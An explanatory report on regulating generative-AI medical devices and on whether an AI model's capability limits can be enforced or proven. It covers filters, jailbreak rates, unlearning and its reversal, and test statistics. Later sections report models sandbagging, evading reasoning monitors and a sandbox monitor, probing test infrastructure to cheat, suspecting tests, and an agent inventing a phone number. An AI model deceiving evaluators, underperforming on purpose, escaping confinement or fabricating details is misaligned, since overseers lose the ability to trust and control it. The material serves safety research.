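UpDoc's design works because conventional software can calculate a dose. Conventional software cannot replace the language model in a device that discusses a patient's symptoms or explains a diagnosis. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, addresses this harder case. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses.

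The paper sets out the competency-based assessment mentioned earlier, which the FDA is considering because nobody could test every possible input and output. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a manufacturer would first run benchmarks on the finished product as hospitals would use it, not just on the language model inside it. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Past patient records might be enough for some devices, while others might need a full clinical study or a "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on a real ward but nobody sees its output.

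Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, including whether the device stays within its scope. Testers would try adversarial prompts, emotional pressure, instructions hidden in the input and long conversations that drift off the subject. A device that refuses too much would also fail. For the alarm, a tester might pose as a desperate nurse who wants a drug dose, then check that the alarm will still mention a drug when it explains a slow heartbeat.

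The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Manufacturers could not use a disclaimer to make a device count as less independent. According to Innolitics, the FDA's position is that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many generative devices will, like the alarm, depend on a rented language model that the supplier can change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's account of the paper, lists options for handling such changes, ranging from an entry in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A PCCP is one option for changes the manufacturer can anticipate.

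The manufacturer must first find out that the model has changed. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA wants suggestions for contracts and technical controls that would help. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and be notified of changes. In 2024 it also proposed running a standard test every night.

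A nightly test would reveal a broad change quickly but could take much longer to reveal a rare one. Suppose an update makes the alarm's language model recommend a dose in one of every 1,000 explanations, and the manufacturer checks 200 new explanations each night. The chance of seeing the problem is about 18% on the first night and 86% within ten nights, and patients would be exposed in the meantime.

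The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which a model's developer could confidentially describe the model, its known failures in healthcare and its commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications. The agency acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

### More monitoring in exchange for more uncertainty

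The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat benchmarks, check for drift, and have clinicians review samples of real conversations.

Innolitics strongly favours this exchange. A study before sale examines one version in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm also points out that manufacturers could postpone much of the cost until they have revenue. It sells services to these manufacturers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about single-version studies is sound, especially if a supplier may soon replace the model.

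The drawback is that some patients would use the device before anyone had the missing evidence. A manufacturer that relies on monitoring can also promise only to find and correct violations of a limit, not to prevent them all. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA already allows evidence collected after sale to fill some gaps, but has been reluctant to use this option.

Manufacturers normally derive a device's acceptance criteria from design inputs, which are written requirements for what the device must do. Lenz also objects that the FDA discusses how to test a generative device against such criteria, but not how to write the requirements when the output varies and the device may keep changing. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. For example, a requirement that the alarm detect at least 90% of episodes leads directly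 to a pass mark, but a requirement that it give a helpful explanation does not, and two clinicians may disagree about whether an explanation is helpful.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, by the October 2026 deadline. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". A manufacturer would show, for example, that its device recognises when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests would make the requirements easier to write, but they would reveal little about tasks that nobody listed.

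The Chamber also wants objective criteria for rating a device's risk, because otherwise manufacturers might describe similar devices differently. It warns that sharp jumps in requirements between risk categories would encourage companies to base their designs on the category boundaries rather than on the actual risk.

Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

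### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks anything it classifies as forbidden. The alarm's manufacturer could use one to block dosing instructions. A simple filter that looks for a number followed by a unit such as mg would catch "give 5 mg" but miss "double what she had this morning". It would also block "the patient received 5 mg an hour ago", which might best explain a falling heart rate.

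Language models used as filters can judge meaning much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation required by about 24%.

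Anthropic then invited the public to break the system by getting it to answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four passed every level within a week, one of them using the same method on every level. A manufacturer could truthfully declare that such filters make violations rare and difficult, but not that the system is unable to produce the forbidden answers.

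Better filters may not close this gap. Glukhov, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user can ask for forbidden information in pieces that each look harmless, or have the model write its answer in a code the filter cannot read. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues proved more generally that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient input filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones for some models. An attacker can disguise a prompt so that the model can decode it but a filter with less computing power cannot.

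A filter also protects only the product that contains it. Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights can run the model without the filter.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to halt the system when it receives data unlike those in its training set. The monitor needs a measure of how unusual an input is. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

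Here x is the new input, μ is the average of the training inputs, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. The distance d is large when a value is extreme or when ordinary values appear in an unusual combination. If d exceeds a threshold, the system stops or calls a person.

Suppose the manufacturer adds such a monitor to stop hospitals from using the alarm on children. A six-year-old arrives with a heart rate of 120 and a systolic blood pressure of 95. Both are close to normal at that age, but in an adult the combination can be an early sign of shock. The alarm's training data contain many adults in shock, so the monitor finds nothing unusual, and the alarm sounds for a child who may be fine. Checking the recorded age would work better here, but the manufacturer can add such a check only for differences it already knows about.

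More complex measures can fail in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa, Teh and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability than photographs like those in the training set, so a monitor based on that estimate would have accepted the house numbers.

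False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will stop the system 590 times, and 495 of those stops, about five in six, will be unnecessary. Staff may ask the hospital to switch the monitor off. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the monitor would then miss more of the unfamiliar inputs.

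For a general-purpose model, the unfamiliarity of an input is a poor indicator of danger. A question about a drug dose, for example, can be dangerous even though the model's training data included many similar texts.

### Removing knowledge from a model

A developer can also try to ensure that the model lacks the knowledge it would need to exceed a limit. One way is to filter that knowledge out of the training data. Another is unlearning, which is further training intended to make a finished model lose particular knowledge.

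In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested the first method by trying to produce models with little knowledge of biological threats. They searched the training data for documents containing suspicious terms, ran a trained classifier on those documents, and removed the ones it classified as dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), on filtered or unfiltered data.

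The filtered models did far worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the safeguards they were compared with.

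Unlearning is cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back easily. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that disrupts a model's internal calculations when it processes dangerous material. The method lowered one model's score on multiple-choice questions about biological threats from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later showed that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could recover most of the lost ability. The method had apparently blocked access to the knowledge but left much of it in the weights.

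In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and asked about the rest. If unlearning had removed the information, relearning some of the facts should not have helped with the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest.

Filtering the training data therefore supports a declared capability limit much better than unlearning does. But the tests measured general knowledge related to biological threats, not whether a person could use the model to build a weapon. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing information from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.

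Both methods have the same weakness when someone supplies the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by a search tool or a user. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about unlearning. A model that can follow instructions and reason about new text can apply knowledge it has only just received. Even if the alarm's language model had never learned about drug doses, it could still suggest one if a nurse pasted in a page from a drug handbook and asked what to give.

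O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with a technique that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text. This gave some protection when the prompt contained dangerous information, but every defence they tested failed when an attacker also fine-tuned the model. A developer can therefore declare what it removed from the training data, but that declaration is little guide to what the same model can do when connected to a search engine.

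Removal can also make a product worse at its declared job. To explain a slow heartbeat, the alarm's language model needs information about drugs that slow the heart, and much of that information appears in the same texts that give the doses.

### Why aviation regulators want the model to stop learning

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training is complete before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. A learned system is locked, so the manufacturer can examine it as part of the aircraft's design and examine each new version in the same way. Evidence gathered about a learning system before certification may no longer describe the software that is flying.

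The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers models that developers train and freeze before approval and leaves learning in operation for later work. EASA also expects manufacturers to define the conditions in which the model may operate and to monitor whether it stays within them. Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's guidance gives manufacturers a method for getting approval for a system that learns in flight. The FAA plans to proceed step by step, starting with lower-risk uses.

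Another advantage of a fixed model is that mathematicians can sometimes prove what it will do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) studied 45 experimental neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. They proved that 42 of the networks, each with only 300 internal units, would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proofs cover every input in those ranges, including untested ones, so they support a real limit on what the networks will do.

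Such a proof applies to one exact set of weights, so someone would have to repeat it if the network changed in flight. Large language models have billions of weights, and a forbidden act such as recommending a dose is much harder to define mathematically than a position or a speed.

When a learned component is too complex to prove safe, aircraft designers can surround it with simpler software. The standards body ASTM describes this approach, called run-time assurance, in F3269. A conventional monitor tracks the aircraft's position and speed, and if the complex component is about to take the aircraft outside safe limits, a simpler backup takes control. UpDoc's maximum dose works similarly. The designer must be able to measure when danger is near and have a safe action ready. A drone can climb or turn away, and an insulin app can refuse to raise a dose. But a device that gives open-ended medical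 advice may have no response that is safe for every patient, because even refusing to answer can do harm in an emergency.

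## Can tests show what a model cannot do?

A developer who cannot build a limit into a system has to look for evidence that the system already has it. For a general-purpose model, this usually means trying many times to make the model do the forbidden thing and reporting that it failed. A model's success is much stronger evidence about its abilities than its failure. If the alarm's language model works out a correct drug dose, the result shows that it can. If it doesn't, it may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused to answer, or the tester may have phrased the question badly or stopped too early.

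Jo and Wilson describe a model from educational testing that makes this difference precise. The slip probability s is the chance that someone who has every skill a question requires still gets it wrong. The guess probability g is the chance that someone without those skills gets it right. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot write a certain program. A working program almost never appears by luck, so g might be 1%. A model that has the skill but little time and no tools might still fail often, so s might be 60%. Then

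P(skill | success) = (1 − s) / (1 − s + g) ≈ 98%

P(skill | failure) = s / (s + 1 − g) ≈ 38%

One success nearly settles the question, but one failure only lowers the probability from 50% to 38%.

Successes can mislead too. Multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. A model may also cheat. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. If it had found the answer there, a careless tester could have credited the model with a task it never performed.

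### What a run of failures shows

Suppose the alarm's manufacturer makes 300 independent attempts to get a drug dose and never gets one. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the solution is close to 3/n. With 300 failures, the bound is 1%. The model may never produce a dose, but the test cannot rule out a rate of 1%, at which a million similar attempts would yield 10,000 doses.

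| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts | Chance of at least one in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |

The manufacturer would need three million attempts without a success to lower the bound to one in a million. The attempts must also be independent. If testers try ten prompts 30 times each, and the prompts differ greatly in how well they work, the attempts provide evidence closer to that of ten independent tests than of 300.

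Even then, the bound covers only attempts like those in the test. If someone later publishes a prompt that works half the time, everyone who copies it will succeed at that rate. The bound also no longer holds if a hospital connects the model to a drug database.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A pass-or-fail result does not show how likely a prompt is to succeed. Two prompts may both fail in a test even though one would succeed once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's chance of success. Most of its experiments calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, which is much faster than sampling millions of answers.

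They found that if p is the success rate of the best of n prompts, −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts gets a dose from the alarm once in a million tries, and the best of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. The manufacturer would have this warning even if its tests had never produced a dose.

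Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten most effective prompts in each test. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they reassure the developer. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the success rate of the best prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

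The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. It can therefore forecast what happens when many more people try the same kinds of attack, but not what happens when someone tries a better kind. The result is also an estimate, not a guaranteed maximum.

### How much more a better test finds

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what someone else could draw out of it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) notes that the testing organisation METR showed in 2024 that changing the elicitation had a much bigger effect on some AI agent tasks than changing the model version.

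Newer measurements show that the gap depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than testers normally allow, counting the tokens used for reasoning. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers in each run.

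| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
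| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The flat results do not prove that the models had reached their limits, because different tools or a different way of using the tokens might have helped. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so that test did not find their limits either.

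A safety margin based on the average gain from better elicitation would be too small for some models. If better elicitation typically adds 12 points, for example, a developer might declare a ceiling of 42% for a model that scores 30%. But the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. Newer models also benefited more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A developer who reuses a margin from an earlier generation is therefore predicting how much the new model will gain from better elicitation.

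Another reasonable reply is that few users have the resources of a government laboratory. Some of the measured gains do overstate what an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told after each answer whether it was correct, but only nine without that feedback. Even the nine-point gain would be smaller for a user who cannot recognise a correct answer.

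The developer could therefore declare a narrower limit, such as "a user with no access to the weights who spends less than $500 will succeed less than 1% of the time". Testers can check this claim. The developer would need to review it regularly, because prices fall and one well-funded user who finds a good method can share it with everyone else.

### Testing on real tasks

Benchmarks have to cover hundreds of questions, which limits how hard a tester can try on any one of them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for also running a few long tasks in the real world and studying the records closely. If an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, a person may help it past.

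In their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000. Development used $25 in tokens, and the other 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A declared ceiling based on the full price would have been far too high, since a user could avoid most of the cost by checking less often.

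Such trials are good at disproving claimed capability limits but much worse at supporting them, because one or two failed attempts are weak evidence that a third would fail. They also can't rank models reliably, and the internet changes between trials. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs, the costs and every human intervention, so that readers can judge how much of a result was the agent's own work.

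### Academic studies that test older models

A developer or regulator might look to published research for evidence that models cannot do something. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

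The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers do not state when testing took place, so the researchers usually had to estimate the date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The way papers describe their results makes this worse. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Of the papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 21% disclosed in the full text whether that feature was on. Small handicaps can also compound. If each of nine choices in a test's set-up preserves 90% of a model's performance, and the effects are independent, only 39% remains.

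Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not show that any particular conclusion is wrong. A current model with better tools might still fail the same tests. But a paper that reports a failure by an old model with unknown settings is weak evidence of what a new model cannot do.

### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

A tester who has access to a model's weights can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in language models by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Mahran recounts in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) that fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought the hidden abilities back. Hofstätter and colleagues found in 2025 that better prompts were enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but in a programming task, one type of hidden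 ability came back only after fine-tuning.

The method works best when the tester has an example of the task itself. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model they had made to underperform. Training on other tasks did not work, nor did training the models to stop refusing. Needing a demonstration seriously restricts the method for dangerous tasks, because someone must first produce a correct dangerous answer, and no demonstration exists for a task that nobody can yet do.

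Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities. Some of the honest models in the same study improved after training, although they had hidden nothing. Whether this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so the declared ceiling should account for abilities that appear after a little training. If users can only send prompts to the developer's servers, the same test may overstate what they can do with the model.

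In 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They still performed worse than o3, an existing model that OpenAI had placed below its capability threshold for stronger safeguards. The result supports a claim that the new models were less capable than o3 on those tests, but it does not show that they were unable to help an attacker.

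Failed fine-tuning is much better evidence than failed prompting that a model lacks a capability. When O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning about biological threats, this was clearer evidence of missing knowledge than any number of questions the models failed to answer.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A test can also mislead because the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. A dishonest developer might train a model to do this to get past a regulator. According to Taylor and colleagues, a developer could also cause it by accident, for example by trying to remove an ability and only suppressing it.

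Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest to see whether testers would notice models underperforming on purpose. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. It had a weaker honest model for comparison and 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity.

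The testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right, fewer than the 2.5 that tossing a coin would give on average. The hardest models to catch had learned to imitate the outputs of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

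This result is less discouraging for a developer who wants to establish a ceiling, because the developer mainly needs to know a model's full performance. Training on a correct demonstration removed the underperformance, even though it did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But the contest is a limited guide to real sandbagging. The researchers trained the concealment into the models, and a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might be easier to detect, or training on a demonstration might not fix it. The study also included too few models to estimate a detection rate.

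There is some evidence on whether models do this without special training. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sandbag when prompted but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. Mahran cites an earlier experiment in which two Claude models appear to have underperformed without being told to, in a scenario that gave them a reason to.

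One way to catch sandbagging is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which Mahran describes, a monitor read the reasoning of models that had sandbagged successfully. It wrongly approved 2% to 6% of these attempts when the models did not know about the monitor, and 16% to 36% when they did.

This check is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for previously tested models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when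 told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

The same tests show how refusals can hide an ability. AISI asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off the monitor 45% of the time. Its success rate across all runs was only 16%, but that reflects the model's refusals as well as its ability, so the 45% figure is the better guide to what it could do.

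A model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases in one alignment test, which checked whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Such suspicion makes it harder to assume that a model will perform the same way after release, although it does not prove sandbagging and this test did not measure capability.

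### Why behaviour alone gives no upper bound

In October 2026, Mahran proved that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish an upper limit on its capabilities unless the model cooperates. The proof begins with what a model can tell apart. Suppose a weak model recognises the name of a drug but ignores the patient's weight, while a strong model takes account of both. The strong model can ignore the weight and give the weak model's answer every time, so no list of questions will distinguish them.

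Let x be any input, and let W(x) and S(x) be what the weak and strong models perceive of it. If the strong model distinguishes everything the weak one does, there is a function h that discards the extra detail, so that W(x) = h(S(x)). If the weak model turns what it perceives into an answer by the rule E, the strong model can use the rule E(h(·)) instead. Its answer is then

E(h(S(x))) = E(W(x))

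This is the weak model's answer for every x, so harder questions and more careful marking make no difference.

A model cannot fake an ability to tell two cases apart. If two patients need different doses and the model cannot distinguish their cases, it must give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong, and a tester who tries both will see the failure. Behaviour can therefore prove that a model draws a distinction, but a failure to draw one may be deliberate. Asking the model doesn't help either, because a test can expose a false claim of ability but not a false claim of inability.

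The theorem assumes that the model's answer depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. Any randomness counts as part of the input. The imitation must also be exact, so the strong model must know how the weak one would answer, including its mistakes. Mahran proves that a suitable answering rule exists, but not that a real model could find or compute it. A tester may catch an imperfect imitation, although a difference from the weak model does not by itself prove concealment. The theorem also covers only what a model can tell apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not enough.

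This matters more when the model is less likely to be cooperating. There is usually little reason to suspect that software that only labels X-rays is holding back. But if a general-purpose model often considers whether it is in a test, evaluators need separate evidence that it is cooperating. The theorem also covers only a fixed model. Fine-tuning creates a different model, so it can expose abilities that no amount of questioning the original would.

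### Evidence from inside the model

Testers can look for concealment in a model's internal activity. They often use a probe, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern such as deception in that activity. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, probes detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also reacted to the honest models' double negatives, and the testers found the results hard to trust.

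Mahran shows that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but if the readings are the same, the model may still represent them differently in a way the probe cannot detect. A second probe helps only if it can distinguish something the first cannot.

Another method is to add random noise to the model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but Tice and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can improve a sandbagging model, probably because the noise disrupts the concealment before the ability. When they instructed models to underperform, noise raised the scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The effect may be weaker on difficult tasks, where the ability could be more fragile. A higher score is therefore good evidence of hidden ability, but a score that doesn't rise is only weak evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

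### Arguing from clear incompetence

A developer can also argue that a dangerous task requires a step the model cannot perform. If the model succeeds at a necessary step at most 2% of the time, it can complete the whole task at most 2% of the time. The developer can therefore test that step instead of the whole task. The step may be harmless in itself, in which case testers can write correct examples of it, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the test thousands of times.

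The argument fails if the step is not necessary. Jo and Wilson distinguish questions that require all of a set of skills from questions that can be answered with any one of several skills. A task that looks like the first kind may turn out to be the second because someone finds another route. A user may also do the difficult step themselves or connect a tool that does it, so the developer has to show that neither is realistic for the people the declaration covers. The 2% figure also comes from failures in a test, with all the weaknesses described above, so the argument is most convincing when the model does very badly even after training.

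Clear incompetence is also becoming harder to find. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks, and on all six the newer models could solve a larger share of the tasks. A developer who relies on a model lacking one skill has to test for that skill again with each new version.

Claims that a system cannot do something are firmest when the necessary information never reaches it. The invented alarm's detection model receives only heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Suppose two equally common groups of patients have identical readings, but one group has dangerously low blood sugar. No calculation on those readings can sort the patients into the right groups more than half the time. Liu (2026) proves a general version of this in *LLM Capability Limits*. Liu also notes that extra reasoning only uses information and tools the system already has, while new information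 or tools can change what it can do.

This ceiling holds for every user, however the model behaves. It would no longer hold if the hospital connected the alarm to its laboratory results. The manufacturer can rule out that connection by fixing the device's inputs, but a chatbot's developer cannot control what users type or paste.

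## Can new abilities be predicted before a model is trained?

Every test described so far needs a finished model, so a developer who wants to declare limits before training has to rely on forecasts. A good forecast would let the developer prepare safeguards before a dangerous ability appeared, or decide not to train the model at all. Researchers can already predict how well a larger language model will predict text, but predicting which tasks it will be able to do is much harder.

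### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. A fall of 0.1 nats raises that probability by about a tenth.

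In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a widely used version of this scaling law in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data cuts the part of the loss above E by about half. A developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses, and predict the loss of a model that costs far more to train.

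This is weak evidence about any particular ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Drug dose calculations make up a tiny part of the training data, so a model could become good at them with almost no visible effect on the average. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that scores on individual tasks follow many different patterns. Some rise steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse.

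### The dispute over emergent capabilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. Models scored no better than chance on a task until, at a certain scale, their scores rose well above it. These abilities became known as emergent capabilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among them. Such abilities worried people concerned with safety, because developers cannot tell from a chance-level score what the next model will do.

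Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A measure such as exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When the team switched to measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct tokens, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models on two standard benchmarks by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Although this measure is continuous, the scores still stayed flat before rising. Snell and colleagues also point out that in many practical settings, people care about an all-or-nothing result.

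### Why a 50-step task seems to jump

Suppose a model has to get 50 steps right to produce a correct answer. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of success is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

Accuracy per step may have improved steadily, but a tester who sees only final answers would find no success when it is 80%, almost none at 90%, and then a model that usually succeeds. This explains the jump after the fact, and it suggests that developers should measure the steps as well as the final answer.

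But developers still can't predict the jump reliably, because small errors in the forecast accuracy for each step have large effects on the predicted success rate for the whole task. On a 50-step task, a developer who expects 97% accuracy per step and gets 99% will see a success rate of 61% instead of 22%. The developer must also know how many steps the task has and whether the model can repair its mistakes. A model that makes an error in 10% of steps but catches half of its errors is effectively 95% accurate, which raises its success rate from 0.5% to 8%. Developers also have to think of a task before they can forecast performance on it. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor that learned to predict instability, the manufacturer had not planned any test of prediction.

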